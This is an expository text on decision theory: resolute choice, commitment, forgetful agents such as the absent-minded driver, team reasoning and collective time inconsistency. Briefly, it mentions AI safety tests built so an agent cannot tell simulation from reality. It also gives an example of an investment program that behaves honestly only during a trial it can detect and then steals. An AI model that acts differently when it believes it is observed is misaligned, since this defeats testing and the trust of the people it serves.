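Whether keeping to a disliked plan is irrational depends on the agent's ends. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) considers Frieda, an agent who has Allais's preferences and foresees that she will later choose the safe option. Like the agent who signs the contract in the Allais tree, Frieda pays to bind herself to the gamble and so chooses a dominated plan.

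Suppose first that Frieda's ends include the risky prospects themselves, not just the outcomes they might bring. If only the prospects still open to her count, she serves her ends at each moment by binding herself, and by playing safe if she is unbound. A sure loss then doesn't prove irrationality, because someone could value certainty enough to accept a worse outcome in every case. If the original prospects still count, as Machina thinks, she should gamble when the time comes.

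Now suppose that only outcomes matter to Frieda. Paying to bind herself is then a mistake, since it costs money in every case. But her preference for playing safe is no longer one of her ends, only one reasonable way of pursuing them. Thoma compares this to a Cookie Monster that cares only about cookies and can keep 40 or toss a coin for 100. Neither choice is irrational, so going against its preference isn't irrational either. Frieda can therefore gamble without having been bound, provided the risk isn't extreme.

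This reasoning fits the Enter tree well. If the later subagent cares only about payoffs, both the sure 5 and the gamble between 0 and 12 are reasonable, and settling lets the subagents avoid a dominated plan. The reasoning doesn't cover temptation, where the later self wants different outcomes and would have to act against its own ends to keep to the plan. It also doesn't help an executive and a manager who disagree about which outcomes are good. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the later subagent may settle, so the subagent at the root still has to predict whether the later one will.

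### Two people and three moves

Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* extends resolute choice to two people with different preferences. Player A moves first, then B, then A again. At each move, the player can stop the game or let it continue. Stopping at the first move gives outcome d, at the second c, and at the third b. If nobody stops, the outcome is a.

Suppose A ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, from best to worst, and B ranks them a, d, c, b. Working backwards:

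1. At the last move, A prefers b to a, so A would stop.
2. B therefore expects b if the game continues. B prefers c, so B would stop.
3. A therefore expects c if the game continues. A prefers d, so A stops immediately.

The result is d, although both players prefer a to d. Two naive players would do no better overall. A would continue in the hope of b, B would continue in the hope of a, and A would then choose b, which is B's worst outcome.

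A resolute pair reaches outcome a, but both agents take a risk by continuing. A gets c, its worst outcome, if it continues and B stops. B gets its own worst outcome if it continues and A stops at the end. A's last move is the only one that requires a sacrifice, because A must give up something it could take by stopping.

Lotito suggests that B might take A's first move as a signal that A intends to be resolute. The signal is weak in this game, because A would make the same move if A planned to take b. If an earlier and a later self of one person made A's two moves, the earlier self could at least know the later one's intentions, but B would still have to rely on those intentions.

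Lotito lists the possible rankings in which the two players have different favourites, one preferring a and the other b. In 36 of these cases, naive and sophisticated play lead to different outcomes:

| What both players prefer to the backward solution | Cases |
|---|---|
| No other outcome | 20 |
| One outcome, which naive play would not reach | 10 |
| One outcome, which naive play would also reach | 4 |
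| Two outcomes, one of which naive play would reach | 2 |

Of the 36 cases, 16 contain a plan that both players prefer to the backward solution, and 2 of those contain two such plans. In the other 20, McClennen's condition rules out resolute choice because at least one player would be worse off. These counts don't show how often cooperation would help in practice, since nothing suggests that real players are equally likely to have each ranking.

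### Choosing between two acceptable plans

When both players prefer two plans to the backward solution, they may disagree about which one to follow. In one of Lotito's two cases, A ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c from best to worst, and B ranks them a, c, b, d. Working backwards again gives d. Both players prefer a and b to d, but A wants b and B wants a.

Lotito proposes that they choose as they would in a bargaining game with binding agreements, using the solution of the mathematician John Nash. Each player's gain is measured from what they would get without an agreement, here d, and the players pick the outcome for which the product of the two gains is largest. This requires utilities as well as rankings. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

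| Outcome | A's gain over d | B's gain over d | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| b | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The players should choose a. If B's gain from b were 4 instead of 1, the product for b would be 32 and they should choose b. Doubling all of one player's utilities would double both products, so it wouldn't change the choice. This method therefore doesn't require the players' utilities to be on a common scale, unlike a comparison of tolerances.

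But the solution was designed for binding agreements, so it selects a plan without ensuring that the players carry it out. If they agree on a, A can still take b at the last move. If they agree on b, B has to let the game continue, even though B prefers c and could get it by stopping.

### When foresight leaves everyone worse off

Naive play reaches an outcome that both players prefer to the backward solution in 6 of the 36 cases. Grout (1982) showed in *Welfare Economics of Decision Making with Changing Preferences* that in all but the most trivial decision trees, there are preferences for which everyone does worse with correct foresight than if they had all been completely naive. He extended the analysis to agents with some foresight and illustrated it with a conflict between a union and shareholders.

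His example fits the same three-move game. From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes a, d, c, b, and B ranks them b, c, a, d. At the last move, A would choose a. B foresees this and would stop at c, so A stops immediately and they get d. If both are naive, A continues in the hope of a, B continues in the hope of b, and A then chooses a, which both prefer to d.

Grout didn't recommend naivety, and the same players could do badly from it in another tree. Lotito removes some of the paradox by treating *a* as a resolute plan whenever both players prefer it to the backward solution. The outcome is the same, but the naive B continues because it mistakenly expects *b*, while a resolute B knows that *a* will follow and has to give up *c*, which it prefers.

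### Commitment devices and their price

A planner who doubts a later subagent's resolve can change that subagent's situation in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a saver who joins a scheme that deducts retirement contributions from her pay. She must give a month's notice to leave, and she pays a penalty if she withdraws money early. If no such scheme exists, she can promise a friend that she will save, which works if she hates breaking promises. Unlike Odysseus's ropes, which left his later self no choice, these devices make the plan more attractive to the later self.

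Commitment can serve different plans. Etchart-Vincent considers someone who would like to drink a little and then stop, but knows they won't stop once they start. They can decide not to drink and throw the bottles away, which helps them carry out the sophisticated plan. Or they can start drinking and arrange for someone to make them stop, which secures the plan they like best. In the Enter tree, a ban on entering would help the agent carry out the sophisticated plan, and a ban on gambling would secure the plan it likes best. Either ban changes the tree, so its success doesn't show that the agent could have kept to the plan in the original tree.

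A root that relies on internal resolve gives up nothing if the resolve holds, but it risks the resolve failing. Enter-Settle would raise the root's score from 23 to 25. If the later subagent gambles instead, the root gets a plan it scores at 20. If the root isn't sure which will happen, MAX+MIN gives entry a score of 20, because payoffs of both 0 and 20 are possible, so even slight doubt keeps the root out. A root that instead averaged the scores of 25 and 20 by their probabilities would enter if it was more than 60 per cent confident that the later subagent would settle.

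Paying for commitment removes the doubt about whether a later subagent will keep to the plan. In the Enter tree, the root would pay up to 1 for commitment, and the fee is wasted only if the later subagent would have settled without it.

A penalty can be cheaper than a fee because nobody has to pay it if it works. In Lotito's game where A ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c from best to worst, A could deposit a sum that goes to B if A takes b. If the sum is large enough, A will prefer a at the last move, B can safely continue, and A gets the deposit back. The players then pay only to set up and enforce the arrangement.

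They also lose some freedom to respond to events. If A discovers before the last move that outcome a has become disastrous, A still loses the deposit by avoiding it. An agent relying on resolve could reconsider without this penalty, but could mistake an ordinary temptation for a good reason to change the plan.

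## Subagents that cannot share their intentions

A deposit is useful when one player cannot be sure what another intends. Jaffray's veto processes don't use deposits because he assumed that subagents, unlike the players in an ordinary game, "cannot hide one another their intentions" and so cannot bluff or betray one another. He also assumed that each subagent knows exactly how much it and every other subagent would give up for the shared aim. He didn't claim that people really reach agreements this way, since nobody knows what arrangements take place in people's minds.

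The premise guarantees less than it seems to, even for one person. The selves who confer at the start can only predict how much the person will tolerate later, and the plan can fail if they predict wrongly, even though nobody bluffed. With separate people, the premise may be false from the start, because they may lie, be unable to talk, or not know what has already happened.

### Understating a tolerance

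Suppose an executive decides at the root of the Enter tree, and a manager decides if E happens. The manager's true tolerance is 3. If the manager declares this, the simple veto process selects Enter-Settle, which the executive scores at 25 and the manager at 10. If the manager instead declares a tolerance of 1, Enter-Settle is vetoed. Only Enter-Gamble remains, which the executive scores at 20 and the manager at 12. The executive can't detect the lie, because a manager whose tolerance really was 1 would have declared the same thing.

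The lie pays because the process has already cut Stay out. If the executive keeps that option as a fallback, it can veto Enter-Gamble by declaring a tolerance below 3. The table gives the executive's score at the root, followed by the manager's score after E:

| | Manager declares 3 | Manager declares 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive declares 3 | Enter-Settle: 25, 10 | Enter-Gamble: 20, 12 |
| Executive declares 2 | Enter-Settle: 25, 10 | Stay out: 23, 8 |

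The executive never does worse by declaring 2, whatever its true tolerance. A manager who expects this does best by telling the truth. The executive's threat to stay out is credible because it prefers staying out to Enter-Gamble, but the threat gives the manager no reason to settle once the executive has entered.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that limits how much a better procedure could help. It applies to rules that use rankings from two or more participants to select one option, without using chance. If at least three options can win and participants may have any ranking, then either one participant always gets its favourite of those options, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

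The theorem doesn't apply directly to the manager's lie, because the veto process asks for tolerances rather than rankings, and only two plans are left in the Enter tree after the cut. With two options, an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The veto process gives subagents a simpler reason to lie. It asks what they would put up with rather than what they like, and it gives way to low tolerances, so it rewards subagents for declaring them.

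The theorem matters if the planner tries to solve this problem by asking for complete rankings of a longer list. The planner can then escape it only by dropping one of its conditions:

- **Let one subagent decide.** If everyone has to follow the root's favourite plan, nobody else's report matters.
- **Restrict the rankings.** Suppose the plans run from cautious to bold, and each subagent likes a plan less the further it lies from its favourite in either direction. An odd number of subagents can then adopt the median favourite, and none of them gains by lying.
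- **Use chance.** The planner can pick a subagent at random and follow its favourite. Honesty is then best for everyone, but the chosen plan may cost the others far more than they would tolerate.

### One payoff and two acceptable plans

Subagents can fail to reach the best plan even when they have nothing to lie about. Suppose two subagents that cannot send messages or see each other's choices must each choose A or B. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

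If the plan is for both subagents to choose B, each accepts it even in the strictest sense, because choosing B is the best it can do given the other's choice. Switching alone would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0. But both would prefer the plan for both to choose A, so a plan that every subagent accepts may not be the best one for any of them.

Piccione and Rubinstein found the same problem with a single person who makes two decisions and forgets the first before reaching the second. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that teams of separate agents miscoordinate in the same way, and that the loss has no upper limit. If the payoff for choosing A together were a million, both subagents would still accept B.

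The problem disappears if the second subagent can see the first one's move. The second then does best to match that move, so the first chooses A. When a decision-maker never forgets anything, a plan is optimal if no subagent can do better by changing only its own move. But this test has to include decision points that the plan never reaches. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to the payoffs above. Suppose the second subagent would choose B even after seeing A. The first then chooses B, and they get 6. Changing only the first move would yield 0, and changing only the reply to A would make no difference, because the first subagent never chooses A. The paper excludes such plans by assuming that every move has at least a tiny probability. The reply to A then affects the expected payoff, so the second subagent does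 better by replying with A.

When the subagents can't see each other's moves, each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A subagent that gives the other a probability q of choosing A expects 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B, so it should choose A if q is above 3/8. A subagent that has no idea what the other will do and uses MAX+MIN also chooses A, because A scores 10 and B scores 6. The subagents will keep choosing B only if they expect it of each other fairly firmly, for example because they have long done so.

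### Reasoning as a team

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such problems in their theory of teams. They define a team as a group of people who share a payoff but have different information. The task is to find the best combination of rules, where each rule specifies what one member does given that member's information. Checking that each rule is best given the others isn't enough, because both subagents pass that check when they choose B.

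Radner showed in 1962 that the check is enough when payoffs are smooth and concave in the members' actions, meaning roughly that a compromise between two sets of actions is never worse than the average of the two. The payoff in the A-or-B problem isn't concave. If the subagents compromise by tossing separate coins to choose between A and B, they get 10 a quarter of the time, 6 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Their average payoff is then 4, which is less than the average of 8 for the two pure plans.

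Team theory identifies the best plan, but a member who has to act alone still needs a reason to follow it. In the theory of team reasoning, developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold, each member asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" The member looks for the combination of actions best for the group and then does its part. Two subagents who reason like this both choose A. Bacharach thought that whether people see a problem as "ours" depends on how they frame it, so a planner can't assume that they will see it that way.

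He also considered teams in which some members don't reason this way. Suppose each subagent reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise chooses B out of habit. If team members choose A, the average payoff is 10w² + 6(1 − w)², which exceeds the 6 they would get from all choosing B only when w is above 3/4. When w is 1/2, the average is 4, so team members should choose B. But a team member who expects other team members to choose A has no reason to switch to B alone, since A then yields 5 on average and B only 3. In this case each would accept A, even though everyone would do better if all chose B.

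In Bratman's account, two people share an intention to do something together when each intends that they do it, their plans for doing it fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Subagents who cannot communicate may be unable to acquire that knowledge. Gold and Sugden objected that conditions of this kind are too easy to satisfy, because they can hold whenever each person simply responds well to what they expect the others to do. Two subagents who have always chosen B could satisfy these conditions. Common knowledge would keep the subagents from choosing differently, but it wouldn't raise their result from 6 to 10.

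### The absent-minded driver

In these examples, each subagent at least knew which decision it was making. Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a driver who doesn't. He is in a bar, planning his drive home along a motorway. If he leaves at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area and gets 0. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he must make the same plan for both.

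If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep going, for a payoff of 1. Suppose he follows this plan and comes to an exit. He thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving would bring 0 or 4, an average of 2. He now wants to leave, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and his tastes haven't changed. But if he would leave here, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first, and he should keep going, as he originally planned.

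Now let him continue with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would be worth 1.25.

On arriving at an exit, he has to decide how likely it is to be the first. If he made the trip many times, he would always come to the first exit and would come to the second on two trips in three. Out of every five arrivals at an exit, three would be at the first, so he gives it a probability of 3/5. Suppose he thinks he can change only what he does now, and that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit:

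- **Leave now:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- **Continue now:** at the first exit, continuing leads to the second, where he expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. At the second exit, it leads to the motel. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Both options are worth the same, so he accepts his original plan and lets the random draw decide. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test.

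Now suppose he thinks that any change he makes here will also apply at the next exit. If this is the first exit, a new probability p is worth 4p − 3p², and if it is the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. He therefore wants to maximise

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The best value of p, the probability of continuing, is now 1/3, which scores 1.8, while the original 2/3 scores only 1.6. So the driver rejects the plan. But if he used 1/3 at both exits, the trip would be worth only 1 when judged from the bar. The change looks good to him because he still gives the second exit a probability of 2/5, which is correct only for a driver who continues two-thirds of the time. The only plan he would keep after reconsidering it this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

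### Which reconsideration is right

Aumann, Hart and Perry thought the driver should consider changing only his present action. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote their argument that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there, but not at the other exit, "where he isn't". He knows that he will reason the same way at both, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry concluded that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox.

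Piccione and Rubinstein found these assumptions plausible but not compulsory. They asked why a driver who will face identical circumstances at the next exit should assume that changing his mind at this one is no evidence of what he will do there. The economist Barton Lipman also doubted that there is only one correct way to model a forgetful agent. The objection is strongest when a single driver makes both choices. If two clerks with the same instructions stood at the two exits, each would control only one choice, and Aumann and colleagues would plainly be right.

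The answer also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. He could count trips instead of arrivals, and divide the probability of each trip equally between the exits it passes. With p at 2/3, a third of trips pass only the first exit and the rest pass both, so he would give the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If he can change only his present action, leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue for certain. These are the possibilities so far, together with a driver who scores any change as he would have scored it in the bar:

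| What the driver thinks he can change | Probability of the first exit | Preferred chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice only | 3/5 | Content with 2/3 |
| Present choice only | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both choices | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Both choices, scored from the bar | None needed | 2/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein give a reason to be wary of counting trips. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller comes to one junction or two, and he can't tell any of the three junctions apart. If he counts trips, he gives the single junction a probability of 1/2. At every junction, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is at the single junction and loses $1 otherwise. He always accepts, so he wins $1.10 after one result of the toss and loses $2 after the other.

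Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that a driver who counts arrivals values the plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 as soon as he comes to an exit, although he was certain to come to one. At the exit he would refuse an offer that he considered fair in the bar. The value rises because trips that reach both exits count twice, and those trips never end in the disastrous area. The driver's decisions don't cause the shift, since a passenger who makes none can experience it too. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) uses a car that leaves with probability 1/2 at each of two exits to show how probabilities can change without new information.

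For someone choosing a plan, the disagreement matters less than it seems. Even Piccione and Rubinstein say that the driver should obviously commit himself to the plan that is best when judged from the bar. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, similarly assume that players choose their plans before the game and are committed to them. The remaining dispute is about whether a driver who has not committed himself would accept the plan on the road.

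The view of Aumann and colleagues is reassuring, but under it the driver also accepts some very bad plans. In a version from Tewolde and colleagues, there are three exits, and the driver gets 6 for leaving at the third and 0 otherwise. A driver who plans to leave at every exit gets 0. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and still get 0, so he has no reason to change. But if he changed all his choices together and continued with probability 2/3 at each exit, he would get 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

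The reassurance also depends on the kind of forgetting. In the original story, the driver can't tell which exit he is at when he reaches either one. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption that decision points fall into separate groups whose members the driver can't tell apart, and finds a case where the plan that is best at the start is no longer acceptable once the driver is on the road.

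### Finding plans for forgetful agents

Researchers have recently returned to these problems, partly because a team whose members can't communicate is mathematically like one forgetful player. Some designers also want software to forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical AI system that screens blood donors and must delete what it learned about anyone it rejects. It also discusses safety tests in which an AI agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real world.

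Finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is NP-hard. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that this is true even if the agent always knows whether it has been at its current decision point before. Finding a plan that every subagent would accept is easier if each considers changing only its present action. A method that repeatedly makes small improvements gets close to such a plan in polynomial time, as long as the required precision isn't too fine. A planner may therefore be able to find an acceptable plan quickly without learning how much better another plan would have been.

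Tewolde and colleagues compared methods on 61 problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny instances. The most successful methods were forms of regret matching. At each decision point, they keep a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current plan, and choose actions in proportion to the positive totals. An acceptable plan is one that no single change would improve, though it may not be the best plan. Regret matching usually found an acceptable plan many times faster than standard gradient methods, and the plan was worth at least as much.

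Forgetting causes less trouble when an agent forgets only its own earlier moves, because it can often work them out from its plan. Polynomial-time methods exist for such cases, and Gimbert and colleagues extend them to some other problems by changing the order of the agent's actions. Like much of this work, theirs does not cover absent-mindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) also excludes it, assuming that players always know how many moves have already taken place.

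Berker and colleagues measure the loss from forgetting by dividing the value of the best plan with full memory by the value of the best plan without it. With full memory, the driver would get 4 instead of 4/3, so the ratio is 3. They also give an upper limit on this ratio that the planner can calculate without finding the best plan. The driver's best chance of reaching home with a fixed random rule is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 1. No trip is worth more than 4, so the ratio can't exceed 4.

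### Notes, signals, conventions and coins

The simplest remedy is to write the plan down. In the A-or-B problem, the note "both choose A" is enough if each subagent reads it and knows the other has read it. A written plan doesn't help the driver, because he already knows his plan and has forgotten only where he is. He needs a mark on the dashboard each time he passes an exit. These marks would be worth up to 8/3 to him in expected payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids from their model to study forgetting itself.

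Berker and colleagues show that if a single decision-maker faces no chance events and always knows whether it has been at a decision point before, full memory adds nothing to the value of the best plan. Recording the plan is then enough. When chance is involved, the agent may also need a record of what it saw. In one example, someone sees which of n equally likely events has happened and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first answer. Even the best plan has only a 1 in n chance of success, while a note of the event would make success certain.

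Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the best memories to preserve is NP-hard when the amount of extra memory is limited. Partial memory can also lead the subagents to accept a plan that is worse than any they would have accepted without it.

Even full memory can do harm when other people are involved. In another of their examples, Alice can let an investment program handle her money after a free trial. The program can cheat during the trial or after it, but Alice will leave if it cheats during the trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program gets 10 for honest service, 15 for stealing the money after the trial, and 0 if it cheats during the trial. If it can't tell whether the trial is over and cheats with probability c at each stage, its expected payoff is 10 − 5c − 5c². This is highest when c = 0, so the program does best by never cheating, and Alice can trust it. If it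 remembers the trial, it will behave well until the trial ends and then take the money. Alice foresees this and leaves, so the program gets nothing.

When a subagent can't pass on everything it remembers or knows, a short signal may be enough. Piccione and Rubinstein describe one officer who can see the battlefield and another who commands the artillery but can't see it. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position but can still tell the second whether to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember its conclusion. A signal works well when the subagents share a payoff, since the sender has no reason to mislead. The manager in the Enter tree does have a reason to mislead, so the executive learns much less from a promise to settle.

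A convention can take the place of a message if both subagents already know it. It can also keep them at B for years, since neither gains by breaking it alone. Conventions are particularly useful when they give similar subagents different roles. Itzhak Gilboa reformulated the driver's problem as a game between two agents, either of whom may have to act first. If both follow the same rule, their best average payoff is again 4/3. But if one always leaves and the other always continues, they get 4 when the one who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Two clerks could agree on these roles in advance, but the driver can't because he has no way to know which role he is playing.

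Randomising helps the driver only if he does it at each exit. If he tossed a coin in the bar to choose between always leaving and always continuing, he would get either 0 or 1. John Isbell proved in 1957 that separate random draws can beat every definite plan only when the decision-maker is absent-minded. In the A-or-B problem they do harm. If each subagent chooses A with probability 3/8, neither has a reason to change, but the average payoff is only 3.75.

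A shared random draw can be valuable when there is an opponent. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer taking a penalty who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot goes as intended only if the two choices match. If the player always chooses left, the goalkeeper can learn to dive that way. If the player tosses a separate coin for each choice, the choices clash half the time. Without a shared draw, the player can guarantee an average payoff of only 0. Using one toss for both choices would raise the guaranteed average to 1, but the player would have to remember the result or keep the coin in view until the kick.

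## Stages decided by several agents with different aims or beliefs

So far, each stage of a plan has had one subagent in charge. But in a couple, a board or a committee, the same people often make every decision together and can talk at any time. Such a group can still abandon its own plan, even if no member would abandon a plan made alone.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose two people share everything they consume and count their interests equally. Each has a constant discount factor, the number by which they multiply a payoff for every period of delay. It is 0.9 for the patient member and 0.5 for the impatient one. A constant factor makes each of them consistent, unlike Strotz's consumer. The group scores a payment by the average of its values to the two members:

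| Payment | Patient member | Impatient member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 next period | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 in two periods | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 14 in three periods | 10.2 | 1.75 | 5.98 |

The group takes the 10 when offered the first pair. When offered the second pair, it plans to wait for the 14, but two periods later it faces the first pair and takes the 10. The patient member always wants the 14 and the impatient one always wants the 10, but how much each of them cares depends on how far away the payments are. When the payments are close, the impatient member would lose 3 by waiting and the patient one would gain 2.6. From two periods away, the impatient member would lose only 0.75 and the patient one would gain 2.1.

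Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a group maximizing any weighted sum of its members' utilities is time-inconsistent if the members value each period's consumption alike and at least two with different discount factors have some weight. If the members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group divides a payoff t periods away by 1 + t, which is the hyperbolic discounting formula economists often use to describe impulsive individuals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person who seems inconsistent may be balancing several motives that are each consistent.

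### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Their main theorem covers much more than weighted sums. It has four conditions:

- **Members.** They all judge the same stream of consumption, each by a discounted sum of utilities, and their discount factors differ.
- **Group utility.** The group ranks streams by a single smooth utility function.
- **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
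- **Time consistency.** The group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

Under these conditions, the group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same factor, the group simply adopts that member's preferences. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), puts it the other way round: every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining the members' utility functions is time-inconsistent. (A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other plan would make one member better off without making another worse off.)

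It is tempting to compromise on a factor of 0.7. But take a change that adds 47 now, subtracts 140 next period and adds 100 the period after. These are its values at each factor:

- At 0.9: 47 − 126 + 81 = 2
- At 0.5: 47 − 70 + 25 = 2
- At 0.7: 47 − 98 + 49 = −2

Both members want the change, but the group turns it down. Jackson and Yariv construct such a change for any discount factor that doesn't belong to a member. The construction needs at least three periods. If the group only compares single payments, it can use 0.7 without violating unanimity.

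Voting doesn't help either. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, three members have factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and they vote on whether to keep a stream as it is or change its first three payments:

| Proposal | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change by +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Change by +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

One majority prefers the first change to keeping the stream, another prefers the second change to the first, and a third prefers keeping the stream to the second change. The member with the middle discount factor therefore doesn't decide the result, which depends on the order of the votes. Jackson and Yariv show that majority rule produces such cycles in any group of three or more whose members differ only in their discount factors, provided that no majority shares the same factor and the choice of streams is unrestricted.

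In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) replace unanimity with a condition called consensus Pareto, and the group then picks a single discount rate using a generalised median. A group with a fixed rate keeps to its plans. But by Jackson and Yariv's theorem, if no member has that rate, the group will sometimes reject a change that every member wants.

### Weights that drift

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, found a way round the theorem by taking apart its last condition. They distinguish three properties:

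- **Time consistency.** This is dynamic consistency: the group doesn't turn against its own plan.
- **Time invariance.** The group ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date.
- **Stationarity.** The group's ranking today of two streams stays the same if both start a period later.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must also give up time invariance or time consistency. It can keep to its plans if its ranking may depend on the date. Jackson and Yariv proved that a condition combining stationarity with time invariance is impossible for such a group. Millner and Heal make the same criticism of Jackson and Yariv's laboratory study, in which nobody had to return to an earlier choice.

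To do this, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. After two periods, equal weights become 0.81 and 0.25, or about 0.76 and 0.24 when scaled to sum to 1. The 14 is then worth 11.3 to the group, so the group waits as planned. Millner and Heal prove that no other pattern of weights makes a weighted sum consistent. They also offer a more natural description of the same group, with fixed weights on each member's lifetime utility, counted from the starting date.

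A group whose members' relative weights change over time needs a plan that depends on how much time has passed. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners who each earn 3 million dollars a year. If they expand, each pays 1 million that year and earns 6 million a year afterwards. Their discount factors are 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of their discounted payoffs is 13 million if they expand at once, 14 million if they wait one year, 14.1 million after two years and 14 million after three. If they never expand, it is 13.5 million.

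The best plan is therefore to wait two years. If the owners then meet and weigh their interests equally again, they face the same problem and again want to wait two years. Even if they foresee this, they never expand, because expanding immediately always scores 13 and waiting scores more whatever they expect to do later.

Bahmani and colleagues, who have in mind an AI agent acting for several people, show that an optimal plan needs no memory except a count of the periods. From some period on, the plan follows the preferences of the most patient person and uses the others' only to break ties. A planner can find an optimal plan in polynomial time unless some discount factors are nearly equal. Finding the best plan that ignores the period is NP-hard.

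### Whether the past should count

The obvious objection to drifting weights is that the patient member's influence keeps growing. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, that member has 357 times the other's weight after ten periods. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives the same weights from different axioms but argues against relying on them for long. He points out that dynamic consistency makes the first period's preferences decisive forever.

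His compromise is to mix the inherited weights with fresh ones in each period. In his example, an agent first wants immediate play as well as work, but over ten periods comes to want play only occasionally. If it always kept the inherited weights, it would play once and then work for ever, which scores 3.2 by its initial preferences. If the inherited weights make up 90 per cent of the mixture, it plays once, works for 14 periods and then plays every tenth period, in line with its later preferences. That scores 3.105 by the initial preferences, a very small loss for the first decision-maker.

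For a fixed group of people, there is a good case for taking the past into account. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who ignores the past would treat them as equally deserving and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada because she has less. Most people would find that unfair. A consistent planner can give each twin her share at the start and let her spend it as she likes. An earlier paper, *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015), also considers property rights as an alternative to joint planning when people share a resource, and voting when they share a public good. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), drifting weights can result from members saving and sharing efficiently, without being imposed from outside.

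In *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, Hayashi (2011) makes a similar argument with Aesop's ant and grasshopper. Each has 2 units of food in summer. The ant saves 1 and the grasshopper eats both. If they split the ant's unit in winter, the ant ends up with 1.5 over the two seasons and the grasshopper with 2.5. But Hayashi doesn't want the winter judgement to be a "slave" of the summer one. He requires the same principles to justify both, so that only the weights depend on what has happened.

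The case is weaker when the group's membership changes. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract. Earlier citizens have no vote, so each generation is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh. The planner then has to treat each meeting of the group as a separate subagent and predict what it will do. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) develops an equilibrium approach for groups that only have to decide when to stop.

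### A bet on the weather

Members who agree about timing may still disagree about facts. Suppose two people will divide a cake tomorrow. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The first thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. If they agree to split the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If instead the first gets the whole cake when it rains and the second gets it when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

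Then it rains. If they meet again and count their interests equally, they reject the plan, because giving the first member the whole cake has an average value of 15 and splitting it has an average value of 20. The second member benefits from calling such a meeting. If both foresee it, the bet is worthless and they are back to 20 each.

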